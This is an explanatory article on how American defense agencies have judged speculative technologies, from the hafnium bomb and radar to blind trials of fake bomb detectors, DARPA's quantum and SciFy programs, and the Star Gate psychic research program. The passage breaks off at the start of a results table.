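# How defense establishments have screened speculative technologies, and when they bet big

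## What must a defense agency know before it funds a speculative technology?

Military and intelligence agencies spend some of their money on speculative technologies, which are devices, materials or effects that nobody has yet shown to work. Since 1939, scientists and inventors have brought American agencies proposals for nuclear fission, electronic computers, artificial intelligence, psychic spying, cold fusion and a bomb that would draw its energy from the metal hafnium. Some of these changed warfare, while others took years of work and produced nothing soldiers could use. Screening is everything an agency does, before committing large sums, to judge whether a proposed technology can work and whether it would matter.

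Officials tend to face the funding decision when someone claims a result that would change warfare if it were true, most experts doubt it, and a rival state may already be working on it. In late 2022, for example, Chinese researchers claimed that the fairly basic quantum computers then available could in principle break encryption used by ordinary messaging apps and spy satellites. Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* reports that experts agreed this would be disastrous if real, though some of them doubted that it was. The claim still raised fears that China had pulled ahead.

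Defense officials often use the term "technological surprise" for a threat they fear, a rival's unexpected lead in a militarily important technology. The standard example is the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Weinberger (2008), in *Scary Things That Don't Exist*, puts this fear at the center of many of the Pentagon's arguments about science. Weinberger, a journalist who had reported for much of a decade on how the American military chooses its research, also gives the main objection: although anything may be possible in the future, not everything is equally possible.

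### Who pays, who advises and who can overrule them

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), created soon after Sputnik, is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It gives its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise". The Office of Naval Research funds a good deal of basic science. Congress set it up in 1946 to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research", a phrase the office still quotes in *About ONR*. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign militaries, so it often first encounters a claim in a report about what a foreign military may have. The CIA had its own Office of Research and Development for longer-range science. A declassified CIA history records that in 1972 the agency's analysts received films of Soviet subjects apparently moving objects by mental power and took the matter to that office.

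These offices can disagree about the same claim. In February 1976 David Brandwein, head of the CIA's Office of Technical Service, wrote to the director of research and development that he had ended his office's support for psychic experiments at the Stanford Research Institute, a contractor in California, and thought it inappropriate to continue. If the research office wanted to take over the work, he wrote, "be my guest" (Brandwein, 1976, *Stanford Research Institute Parapsychology Research*). By then, according to the CIA's *Stanford Research Institute (SRI) Investigation into Parapsychology*, the Office of Naval Research and a second Navy command had each independently decided to fund the same laboratory.

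When a proposer can apply to several defense offices, one official's poor judgment is less likely to stop a good idea, but a bad idea is also more likely to get funded. If five offices judge a worthless claim independently, and each has a 20% chance of being fooled into funding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Military sponsorship is therefore weaker evidence for a claim than it sounds.

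The advisers have less money and usually less at stake. JASON, a group of a few dozen independent scientists, advises the government on technical defense questions, mostly in reports that the public cannot read. Its members choose their own colleagues, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that this keeps officials from packing the panel with political allies. The Institute for Defense Analyses is a private nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. The National Academies, also private, assemble committees of specialists when an agency or Congress wants a formal review. None of these bodies can stop a program. Weinberger reports that JASON and the Institute for Defense Analyses both raised technical objections to the hafnium bomb, and that DARPA acknowledged the criticism but defended the work.

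Congress can stop a speculative project, as it eventually did with hafnium. It can also order work that an agency never asked for, or keep an advisory group that an agency wants to drop. In 2019 Pentagon officials tried to let JASON's contract lapse, and Congress directed the department to make a new arrangement with the group (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). JASON was still at work in May 2026, when a Pentagon office sought a contractor to run the group's four annual meetings in a notice titled *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

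### Real, buildable, useful

An agency needs to know whether the claimed effect is real, whether engineers could turn it into a working device, and whether the device would be worth having in a war. Asking "Does it work?" conflates these questions, which have different answers and call for different experts.

The hafnium bomb ran into trouble on the first of these. In 1998 Carl Collins, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported that X-rays from a used dental machine had sped up the release of energy from a nuclear isomer of hafnium-178, a long-lived, high-energy state of the nucleus. Weinberger found that nearly ten years later no independent group had reproduced the result.

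Physicists routinely make antimatter, and it releases enormous energy when it meets ordinary matter. But nobody knows how to produce or store enough of it for a weapon, or whether anybody ever will, so the idea fails on engineering rather than physics. Hafnium would probably have failed on engineering too. Weinberger puts the cost of the hafnium isomer at $1 billion a gram, and a gram stores about as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT. An official could have compared those figures before anyone ran an X-ray experiment.

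Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place in a solid near room temperature, shows that the answer to the third question, whether a technology would be useful, can be independent of the answers to the other two. Weinberger could find nothing in the open literature to explain how cold fusion would become a weapon, even if it were real. But a compact energy source would interest the Pentagon for other reasons. A claim that has no value to an office concerned with weapons of mass destruction might be very valuable to one concerned with fuel.

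Most of the doubt about the Chinese code-breaking claim was over whether the small quantum computers of 2022 could break common codes. Physicists already accepted that a large enough quantum computer could, and nobody disputed that breaking those codes would matter.

DARPA's Scientific Feasibility program, or SciFy, funds research on separating claims in this way. Research teams write software that breaks a technical claim into parts and checks each one against the literature, data and simulations. DARPA warns in *SciFy* that a capability may be possible in its parts and still be impractical as a whole. One team illustrated this for Scientific American with an imaginary self-repairing armor. The material would have to stay solid in both polar cold and equatorial heat, so if a simulation showed it melting in that heat, the armor would be impractical even if the chemistry of self-repair were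 sound.

DARPA's older tool is the *Heilmeier Catechism*, a list of eight questions for anyone proposing a program, which former director George Heilmeier drew up in the 1970s. The questions cover usefulness ("Who cares?"), risk, cost, time and the "exams" used to check progress. None is directly about whether the underlying effect exists. The closest is a request that proposers explain why they expect to succeed, and they can usually give reasons.

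### Two ways to be wrong

An agency can fund a technology that does not work or miss one that does. Given the same evidence, an official who demands stronger proof will fund fewer technologies that don't work but will also turn away more breakthroughs, so the agency can reduce both mistakes only by getting better evidence.

The first mistake wastes money and the time of good scientists, and sometimes much more. In the late 1970s George Keegan, a former head of Air Force intelligence, warned publicly that the Soviet Union was close to a beam weapon that could destroy American warheads in flight. The suspect site in Kazakhstan turned out to have nothing to do with lasers. By then, according to a Washington Post retrospective that Weinberger cites, the alarm had helped prompt the research that led to President Reagan's multibillion-dollar "Star Wars" missile defense program.

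People who worry more about rejecting a technology that later works often cite Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, who doubted that anyone would extract useful energy from the atom. They also cite the New York Times, which doubted the Wright brothers. Weinberger thinks these stories prove little, since the doubters of flight were journalists and Rutherford spoke before anyone had demonstrated fission. His reply is less convincing for Rutherford than for the Wrights, because officials who screen speculative technologies must also judge them before a demonstration. Rutherford was the leading expert in his field, and his opinion was reasonable on the evidence of 1933, but within twelve years it was badly wrong. Weinberger is still right that specialists saw the change coming well before the public did. Once physicists had published on fission in early 1939, people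 who followed the field understood what it might mean, and an agency in touch with them had years of warning.

An agency sees the invoices and embarrassing headlines when a program it funded fails, but it doesn't notice that it missed a technology until a rival uses it. Which mistake an official fears more probably depends on the job. DARPA, for example, exists to prevent missed technologies.

### The arithmetic of a long shot

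There is a simple rule for weighing the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is real, buildable and useful, *B* the benefit if it is (after the cost of development), and *C* the cost of a test that would settle the matter. The test is worth its price when

*p* × *B* > *C*.

If a test costs $1 million and the technology would be worth $10 billion, the agency should pay for the test only if the technology has a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of working. The expected benefit is $10 million if the chance is 1 in 1,000, but only $100,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

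The probability *p* is the product of the answers to the three questions. If the effect has a 1% chance of being real, engineers would have a 20% chance of turning a real effect into a device, and the device would have a 50% chance of mattering, then *p* is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000. One reason to keep the questions separate is that people who find an effect exciting tend to estimate the first number and forget to multiply by the others.

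The rule's weakness is that it requires the number screening is supposed to produce. Before testing a claim, an official must know whether its chances are nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and nobody is good at telling those apart, since both just feel very unlikely. A weather forecaster learns from hundreds of forecasts a year, but someone who assigns 1-in-10,000 odds to strange weapons will never see enough of them to find out whether the odds were right. Erica Briscoe, who manages SciFy, told Scientific American that judging feasibility is "a bit of judgment and a bit of art". The program's first trial, on materials science, suggests that even specialists' estimates may not be firm. Clayton Kerce, a member of one of the teams, recalled that human experts who saw the software's analysis changed their own assessment 19% of the time.

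The benefit is softer still, because the proposer can imagine it as large as necessary.

| Chance that the technology works and matters | Expected benefit if success is worth $10 billion | Expected benefit if success is worth $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $1,000 | $100,000 |

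The 1-in-100,000 claim is a waste of $1 million in the middle column but a bargain in the right-hand one, even though nobody has learned anything new about the physics. Having a rival makes it easy to assume the larger benefit, which can then include avoiding defeat. DARPA defended the hafnium work in roughly this way, arguing that the experiment was doubtful but the possibility of technological surprise justified continuing. The Pentagon encouraged this thinking in its 2002 list of militarily critical technologies, where it cited fission as a precedent for isomers. It said that less than six years separated the first paper on fission from the first operational use of nuclear weapons, but the paper appeared in January 1939 and the weapons were used in August 1945, more than six and a half years later.

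A rival's interest may also be some evidence that the technology works, which would raise *p* a little. But it is poor evidence if the rival's officials are reasoning the same way about American interest.

Weinberger argues that effort on an exotic threat should match the actual chance of its appearing. That is correct, but the official still has to estimate that chance. Her treatment of Keegan's beam weapon suggests a more practical method, which is to list the breakthroughs the Soviets would have needed and ask physicists how likely each one was. Critics at the time had already pointed out that another country was unlikely to have secretly made an advance in basic science that the rest of the world's scientists knew nothing about. As Weinberger says of missile defense, there is no end to the capabilities the Pentagon might buy, so any number of proposals can pass an expected-benefit rule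 once their sponsors have inflated the benefit. An agency with a fixed budget has to rank these proposals by expected benefit per dollar, which at least makes the inflated claims compete with each other.

### Small tests and large commitments

Funding inexpensive tests can be good policy even if nearly all of them fail. If an agency runs 100 tests at $1 million each, and each tests a claim with a 1-in-1,000 chance of yielding $10 billion, it spends $100 million for an expected benefit of $1 billion. There is about a 90% chance that all 100 claims fail. In that case, a legislator reviewing the record would see only failures, even though the agency was right to run every test. DARPA makes small awards, called "seedlings", whose stated purpose is to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

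A large commitment is another kind of decision. Here it means a program that costs more than about 0.1% of a country's GDP in the years it runs, or that reorganizes a national effort around one technology. The threshold is a convention, though past programs give it some support. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts peak spending at 0.4% of American GDP for both the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, and at 0.1% for the energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. The national security site Lawfare equates 0.4% with about $100 billion a year today, which puts the threshold at $25 billion or somewhat more. DARPA's entire budget for fiscal 2026 was $4.3 billion, about a sixth of the threshold. The first three SciFy contracts came to nearly $12.6 million, as Military & Aerospace Electronics'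 *Three groups seek to automate how to assess enabling technologies* (2024) reported, or about one two-thousandth of the threshold.

A country can run a hundred small tests at once, but it can afford only one or two programs on the scale of Apollo, so it cannot count on a rare success among them to make up for the failures. Such a large program also takes scientists and factories away from other work, and contractors and legislators gain reasons to keep it going. DARPA could not pay for a program of that size, so the decision passes from program managers to a president and Congress.

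The probability of success also has to be much higher for a program this large. Spending $25 billion a year for five years costs $125 billion. At odds of 1 in 1,000, success would have to be worth $125 trillion to justify that cost, around four times what the United States produces in a year, compared with $250 billion at even odds.

One encouraging experiment is far from enough to justify a national program. If one of 1,000 claims is real, and a test always detects a real effect but also gives a false positive one time in twenty, the real claim will pass along with about 50 false ones. A claim that passes therefore has about a 1 in 50 chance of being real. With $10 billion at stake, those odds justify spending up to $200 million to find out more.

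## How are claims tested before large sums are spent?

### A calculation: the death ray and radar

The cheapest way to learn more about a claim is to do the arithmetic. Early in 1935, Britain's Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory at Slough, whether a radio beam could disable an enemy pilot in flight. Germany already had more than a thousand modern military aircraft, and a new committee of scientists under Henry Tizard was looking for a way to stop them. Watson-Watt gave the problem to an assistant, Arnold Wilkins. According to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*, Watson-Watt asked him in a note how much radio power would heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at a distance of 5 kilometers, and Wilkins guessed that the water represented an airman's blood.

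Watson-Watt's memorandum to the ministry set an easier target. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* gives the assumptions: the beam had to warm a man by 2°C in ten minutes from 600 meters away, and the man absorbed all the radio energy that reached him. The rest of the sum is easy to reconstruct. Treat the man as 75 kilograms of water with one square meter facing the beam. Warming him by 2°C takes about 630,000 joules, which is roughly 1 kilowatt for ten minutes. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere, so to put that much on each square meter at 600 meters it must radiate

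1.05 kW/m² × 4π × (600 m)² ≈ 4.7 million kW.

Austin (1999), in *Precursors to Radar*, puts the power required at about 5 million kilowatts with a simple antenna. An antenna that concentrated the beam about 160 times would reduce this to 30,000 kilowatts. The BBC's short-wave station at Daventry, which broadcast to the British Empire, radiated 10 kilowatts.

Every assumption here favored the death ray. A real pilot would not stay within 600 meters for ten minutes, and the skin of a metal aircraft would shield him anyway. The rejection is safe because a weapon that fails under generous assumptions will also fail under realistic ones.

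Watson-Watt ended the memorandum by offering figures on the "still difficult, but less unpromising, problem of radio detection". Wilkins did that calculation too. A bomber with a 25-meter wingspan would behave like an antenna for radio waves 50 meters long, so a transmitter on the ground would drive a current in the wings and the wings would radiate some of the energy back. He and Watson-Watt imagined a bomber 6 kilometers up and 6 kilometers away, which is 8.5 kilometers in a straight line. Austin reconstructs the steps for each ampere of current in the transmitting antenna:

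- The field at the aircraft is 2 × 60 ÷ 8,500, or about 14 millivolts per meter. The factor of 2 comes from the ground, which reflects a second wave in step with the direct one if the antenna is 18 meters high.
- That field drives a current of about 1.5 milliamperes in the wings.
- The current produces a field of about 15 microvolts per meter back at the receiver.

Short-wave transmitters of the time ran at about 15 amperes, which gives a field strength of about 230 microvolts per meter. Watson-Watt allowed generously for losses and told the ministry to expect about 100, which ordinary receivers could easily detect. He still worried that he and Wilkins had "got a factor of ten wrong", though he thought even that would not be fatal.

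This estimate also rested on idealized assumptions, such as wings that lost no energy and lay exactly parallel to the field. In this case the assumptions made success look more likely, so officials were right to want a demonstration. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding backed a £10,000 grant on condition that a trial succeeded, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*.

The trial took place on February 26, two weeks after the first draft on detection reached the ministry, and nearly all the equipment already existed. The BBC's Daventry station supplied the radio waves and the air force supplied an old Heyford bomber. The receiver had previously been used to measure the ionosphere, as Science Museum Group's *Storage box for radar apparatus used by R Watson-Watt in 1935* records. Watson-Watt, Wilkins and one official watched a cathode-ray tube in a field about 10 kilometers from the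 transmitter. They had connected two antennas to cancel the direct signal from Daventry, so any movement on the screen should come from the aircraft. On the first pass the bomber flew too far east and they saw nothing. On the next two passes they saw what Wilkins called a "rhythmic beating", and they estimated the range at about 8 miles, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). By Good Friday 1939 Britain had 20 working radar stations along its coast.

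The method depends on the proposer naming a mechanism that known physics covers. No one could have done the same calculation for an atomic bomb in 1935, because fission had not yet been discovered.

### Questions and panels

A proposal may pass a check of its arithmetic and still be vague about what it promises. DARPA evaluates every proposed research program with the Heilmeier catechism, a set of eight questions printed in Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist*. Proposers must first state their objectives "using absolutely no jargon". They then explain how the job is done today, the limits of current practice and what is new in their approach. After answering questions about usefulness, risk, cost and time, they must name the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success.

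Watson-Watt's work on radar would have done well on these questions. His objective was to locate aircraft by radio, his new idea was to detect the radio waves reflected from their wings, and his exam was to fly a bomber past a transmitter. But someone selling a worthless bomb detector can also state a plain objective, name a price and explain who would care. The question about exams is the hardest for such a seller, but only if the agency then holds the exam.

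Agencies also consult panels of experts, and a panel's verdict depends a good deal on its members. Tizard's committee had five: Tizard, the physicist Patrick Blackett, the physiologist A. V. Hill and two Air Ministry officials, H. E. Wimperis and A. P. Rowe. Austin takes the choice of a physiologist as a sign that the committee expected to attack pilots. The committee's brief was air defense in general, so it could drop the death ray and take up detection within weeks. A panel of death-ray specialists might have spent a year debating antennas. Having two officials on the committee also helped. Rowe asked Watson-Watt for more technical detail and then went to Daventry as the observer.

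Appointing reviewers with known views can settle the outcome in advance. The CIA had outsiders evaluate remote viewing, the claimed ability to describe a distant target by psychic means. A statistician sympathetic to the research and a psychologist known for doubting it read the same experiments and drew opposite conclusions.

Adding members to a review panel helps only if they make different mistakes. If five panelists are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five trained in the same specialty and rely on the same calculation, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time.

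### Blind trials

When a proposer says it has a working device, an agency can test it. In 1998 the Department of Energy asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory in New Mexico, whether a handheld device called the DKL LifeGuard worked. The manufacturer charged $6,000 to $15,000 for it and advertised that some models could detect a living person up to 500 meters away through any material.

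Sandia's staff set five large crates in a line and hid a person in one of them. A senior manager from the manufacturer operated the device. While he could see which crate the person entered, he found the right one 10 times out of 10. Sandia then made the test double-blind, meaning that neither the operator nor the investigators knew the answer, and he was right 6 times out of 25, where guessing would average 5. He blamed the "sharp edges" of the crates, although the company had claimed in its literature that there were "no known countermeasures".

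The LifeGuard belongs to a family of detectors that work like a dowsing rod, the stick that supposedly swings toward hidden water. Dale Murray, who led the Sandia test, later examined the MOLE, a British explosives detector, and recognized it as an older American fake with a new label. He tested it anyway because without a rigorous test, he said, "there would be people that would be unconvinced" (Longreads, *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors*, 2013). The National Institute of Justice's *Double Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* reports the result.

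The MOLE's manufacturer, Global Technical, also sold a detector named the GT200, and the Mexican government bought more than 940 of them. A former president of the Mexican Academy of Sciences offered to supervise a test, but the army declined, citing its purchase contract. In 2011 a judge in a drug case ordered a test. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) describes the procedure, in which most of the effort went into ruling out excuses beforehand. Two soldiers placed eight cardboard boxes wherever they liked in an empty ballroom and signed a statement that the conditions suited the device. When everyone could see where the sample was placed, the operator found it 4 times out of 4, so the room and boxes were not interfering. Three coin tosses then chose the box for each blind trial.

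| Device | Hidden target | Correct in blind trials | Expected from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LifeGuard | A person | 6 of 25 | 5 |
| MOLE | About 20 grams of C4 explosive | 6 of 20 | 5 |
| GT200 | More than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets | 3 of 20 | 2.5 |

The three devices together scored 15 in 65 trials, against 12.5 expected from guessing, a difference that chance could easily produce. Twenty trials are enough to test a device that is supposed to work. A GT200 that found the right box even half the time would have had only a 0.1% chance of scoring exactly three. The soldiers complained of fatigue, marijuana fumes from an envelope, and having no dog to help with the search. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís concluded that the operator makes the antenna swing toward where he expects the target to be, perhaps without knowing it. That would explain why honest, experienced soldiers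 trusted the device.

The Mexican test took one day, and a similar test, for the price of some cardboard boxes, could have shown buyers that the devices did not work. Mexico had by then spent about $20 million on the GT200, based on the lowest price Mochán and Ramírez-Solís found. Thailand also received similar devices, and Iraq received the most, about 5,000, according to Tufts University's *International arms trade*. It puts total sales at more than $85 million and dates the purchases to 1999–2010, after the LifeGuard test. In 2009 bombers got past Baghdad checkpoints that used one of these devices, the ADE 651, and killed nearly 300 people in two attacks, according to Sandboxx's *The ADE 651 bomb detector was one of the worst cases*.

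### Independent replication

When only a specialist with the right apparatus can look for a claimed effect, the usual check is independent replication, in which people with no part in the original result and no stake in it repeat the experiment. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much the repeat should change confidence in the claim.

Suppose an official gives a claimed effect a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. The experiment comes out positive 80% of the time if the effect is real and 5% of the time if it is not. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and each independent positive result multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. After *n* positive results the probability that the effect is real is

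16ⁿ ÷ (16ⁿ + 9,999).

One positive result therefore raises the chance that the claim is true to only about 0.16%. The claim is still almost certainly wrong, even though a newspaper would report the result as a breakthrough. Three positive results raise the chance to 29%, which is enough to justify spending large sums on an important technology.

This assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that all the laboratories share a flaw, such as contaminated material from a single supplier, that makes every experiment come out positive whether or not the effect is real.

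| Positive results in a row | Chance the effect is real, if errors are independent | Chance the effect is real, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.51% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.41% |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw lowers the probability that the effect is real from 29% to about 0.5%, and further positive results do not raise it. The fourth even lowers it slightly, because the flaw always produces a positive result in this experiment, while a real effect sometimes does not.

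An official reading a replication report should therefore look first at what the second laboratory did differently, because a team that borrows the original apparatus may repeat its error. *Quality Assurance*, a guide to experiments with electric and magnetic fields, notes that some equipment exposes its subjects to vibration as well as to the field, so the vibration might cause a result. For this reason, the guide treats a repeat in a second laboratory or a second exposure system as especially important.

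In the same example, a negative result has a 20% chance if the effect is real and a 95% chance if it is not, so it divides the odds that the effect is real by nearly five. One positive result followed by two negative ones leaves the claim less likely to be true than it was before any experiments.

### Paying in stages

When a machine does not exist yet and so cannot be tested in a blind trial, an agency can release the money in stages. To receive each new round, the project must pass a go/no-go gate by reaching a preset measurement. DARPA does this in its current program on fusion in solids and, on a larger scale, in the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in July 2024 and aims to find out whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines a useful machine as one whose computations are worth more than they cost.

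| Stage | What the company must do | Maximum award | Active companies, October 8, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Describe a machine with a plausible path to construction | $1 million | 2 |
| B | Write a research plan, with its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Work with a government team that checks whether the machine can be built and will run as intended | $300 million | 6 |

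Nearly 20 companies entered Stage A in April 2025 (DARPA, 2025), and 11 were in Stage B that November. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final stage through an earlier pilot program. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined them in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). It is hard to tell how many companies have failed, because DARPA takes companies off its list when they complete a stage and puts them back only when they sign the next contract.

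Paying the maximum to 20 companies in Stage A, 11 in Stage B and 6 in Stage C would cost just under $2 billion, compared with more than $6 billion for taking all 20 through every stage. Actual commitments are lower so far. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) puts the new Stage C funding at about $200 million, on top of more than $650 million that DARPA had already invested in possible suppliers. Together, these sums are about a thirtieth of what a large commitment would cost in a single year.

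In Stages A and B, reviewers mostly judge documents rather than measurements, and a company can write an excellent plan for a machine that will not work. Micah Stoutimore, who manages the program, said that Stage C is where DARPA begins "moving from plans to proof", as Stanciuc reported. A company can also be offered money outside this process before DARPA finishes its review. On the day the Pentagon announced the new Stage C funding, it also announced a conditional loan commitment of about $150 million for PsiQuantum's manufacturing and prototypes, while DARPA was still checking whether the company's design would work.

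DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. If so, the forecast doesn't require much confidence in any one of them, since six companies with an 11% chance each would give about even odds of at least one success. But they share one obstacle. DARPA's definition of success depends on what the computations are worth, so all six could fail if valuable uses turn out to be scarce. The Pentagon is still looking for military uses, and DARPA plans to start a series of workshops on applications before January 2027.

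### Automating the first look

All these methods take specialists' time, and there are more technical claims than specialists can read. DARPA is trying to use its SciFy software to greatly reduce the time they spend on a first review. In Farscape, one team's system, AI agents gather evidence on a claim, rank the evidence by importance and reach a verdict. The software then combines the agents' verdicts into an overall rating. Another team, led by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, received $3.8 million, according to the university.

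DARPA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory are testing the systems in three "technical sprints", on materials science, AI and quantum computing. Scientific American reported in May 2026 that teams in the materials sprint had 48 hours to assess a set of claims with their software. One claim was that fluorine-containing additives would let lithium-ion batteries operate at up to 10 volts. All the teams reached "moderate" agreement with human specialists, which was DARPA's goal. As of that report, DARPA was still evaluating the AI sprint, and the quantum sprint had not started.

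Agreement with specialists is a limited measure of success, because software that copied their mistakes would score well on it. Clayton Kerce recalled, before DARPA had compiled the official numbers, that the specialists revised 19% of their assessments. They may have done so because the software found evidence they had missed, or because they deferred to its confident-sounding answers.

Scoring the software on claims that later experiments have settled would be more informative. DARPA's earlier SCORE program and a more recent contest, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, come closer to this by focusing on whether published findings will replicate, which a laboratory can test. The contest recently finished its second round, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. The center points out that replicability is only one part of whether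 a finding deserves trust. A military buyer would still need to know whether anyone could build the device.

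## Why did the United States fund psychic research for over twenty years?

From 1972 to 1995, American military and intelligence agencies paid for research on psychic spying, and several tried to use it. Most of the work was on remote viewing, the claimed psychic ability to describe distant targets. In *Star Gate*, Edwin May, who joined the research in 1975 and later directed it, puts the total cost at more than $20 million, or about $1 million a year.

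The CIA began paying for experiments at the Stanford Research Institute in 1972, the year its analysts received the films of Soviet psychics. It stopped paying in 1977, but military offices kept the work going. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) dates the Defense Intelligence Agency's direct involvement from about 1985. From then on, that agency and an Army medical research command supplied most of the money. The Stanford program closed in 1989, and the research moved the next year to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defense contractor. The Defense Intelligence Agency's program was named Star Gate in the early 1990s. Its staff used remote viewers to collect intelligence, ran laboratory studies and tracked psychic research abroad.

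### Early hits

Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ, who ran the early Stanford experiments, wrote in 1975 that the research might never have won support without three apparent successes. In one, a viewer given only the map coordinates of a place in West Virginia described the terrain and then a secret underground facility. He apparently named code words and staff accurately enough to prompt a security investigation. He then described a site in the Urals, and the sponsor's staff called both accounts substantially correct.

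The third success was a drawing of a large crane at Semipalatinsk, a Soviet test site. A government analyst concluded that the viewer must have seen the crane by remote viewing or heard about it from someone who knew the site. But the analyst still judged the session a failure because the wrong details far outweighed the crane.

Stories like these are hard to weigh because nobody can say how often guessing would do as well. A viewer who works for an intelligence agency can assume that Soviet coordinates mark a military site, and many such sites have cranes. It is also unclear how many failed sessions the sponsors passed over when they chose the best ones. The code words are harder to explain as guesses, but no one could rule out afterward that the viewer had learned them in some ordinary way.

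### How a trial worked

Controlled experiments were supposed to provide the missing odds. In the early ones, an experimenter called a "beacon" traveled to a randomly chosen site while the viewer described it from the laboratory. A judge then tried to match the transcripts to the sites. Viewers could pick up clues from how long the beacon took to drive to the site. They also sometimes mentioned the previous day's target, and because the experimenters never used a site twice, the judge could use such remarks to rule sites out.

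A few remarks of this kind can produce an impressive score. Suppose a judge has to match five transcripts to five sites. A judge who guesses will get one right on average. If stray remarks settle three of the matches, the judge will guess one of the remaining two on average, for an average score of four out of five with no psychic ability involved.

The later experiments mostly used photographs from *National Geographic* and went like this:

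1. A random procedure picks the target from a set of 100 photographs.
2. The viewer, who has no contact with anyone who knows the target, draws and describes it.
3. A judge who does not know the target either receives the description and five photographs, which are the target and four decoys.
4. The judge ranks the photographs from 1, the closest match to the description, to 5.
5. The rank of the true target is the score for the trial.

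If the description contains no information about the target, the target is equally likely to receive any rank. It comes first one time in five, and its average rank is 3. The researchers reported results as an effect size:

effect size = (3 − average rank) ÷ √2.

The √2 is the standard deviation of a single rank under pure guessing. Chance would give an effect size of 0. An effect size of 0.2 corresponds to an average rank of 2.72, and 0.5 to 2.29. A viewer whose target always ranked first would score 1.41. Over 100 trials of pure guessing, the effect size will fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time.

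With this scoring, no one has to decide whether a vague sketch "looks like" its target, but descriptions get no extra credit for detail. A description just good enough to separate a waterfall from four decoys gets the same rank as one that names the waterfall. The method can therefore show that descriptions contain some information without showing that they contain enough for an intelligence officer to use.

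### Why a negative review did not end it

In the mid-1980s the Army Research Institute asked the National Research Council to review unusual ways of improving human performance. In 1988 the council's panel reported some support for a few techniques, such as guided imagery, and little or none for others, including learning during sleep and remote viewing. The panel questioned whether the remote viewing experiments showed any paranormal effect, because they were flawed.

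But the panel had reviewed only unclassified research through 1986. The program's supporters could answer that newer, secret experiments had fixed the flaws, and researchers carried out perhaps 50 to 100 more studies over the following years. Secrecy made that claim hard to check. Ray Hyman, a University of Oregon psychologist who served on the 1988 panel, later wrote that secrecy had kept the work from peer review until the program's last year or so and had kept other laboratories from repeating promising results. He counted only ten adequate experiments from more than twenty years of research.

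The low cost also protected the program. May calls its funding "almost round-off error" compared with military and intelligence budgets. At that price, even a very small chance of success was worth paying for. Someone who had seen a few positive experiments could easily believe there was such a chance, and a single year's results were unlikely to change their mind.

Fear of Soviet work gave officials a reason to continue their own research and influenced the experiments. Soviet researchers had reported that one person could alter another's body from a distance, so SAIC tested the claim. An observer watching a person in another room on a video monitor tried to influence them at random intervals. The subjects' skin responses were somewhat stronger during those intervals, with an effect size of 0.39. In July 1995, more than three years after the Soviet Union broke up, an intelligence manager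 who used Star Gate told an interviewer that he believed in the phenomenon partly because of what he knew about Soviet work, although his own analysts were very skeptical.

Congress helped too. Star Gate's last manager said he could recruit clients largely because of a congressional mandate. About half the groups he approached agreed to try the service, which was free, and their problems were so difficult that several described themselves as "grasping at straws". In the program's final year, Congress asked the CIA to consider taking it over.

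### The 1995 evaluation

The CIA first wanted the National Research Council to review the program again. The council refused. According to a CIA memo, the chairman of its behavioral sciences commission considered the 1988 study definitive. The memo recommended hiring the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit whose president, David Goslin, had been a senior official at the council. The CIA signed the contract in June 1995.

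The agency asked whether the research met accepted scientific standards and whether the program was useful to the government. It wanted separate answers because the subject was controversial. It also asked whether changes might produce better results. The evaluators had to rely on material from the government's own programs, and they did not review the work on foreign research.

To assess the research, they deliberately chose two reviewers who disagreed. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, had published work favorable to paranormal explanations, while Hyman was a well-known skeptic. Utts and Hyman received about 80 publications, many of which summarized several experiments, and wrote separate reviews before trying to resolve their differences. The panel also included two research psychologists with no background in the subject, Michael Mumford and Andrew Rose,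 with another statistician as an adviser.

Utts and Hyman both concentrated on SAIC's ten experiments, which were the most recent and the best documented. Six of them involved remote viewing.

| What SAIC tested | Trials | Effect size | Probability of doing at least this well by luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
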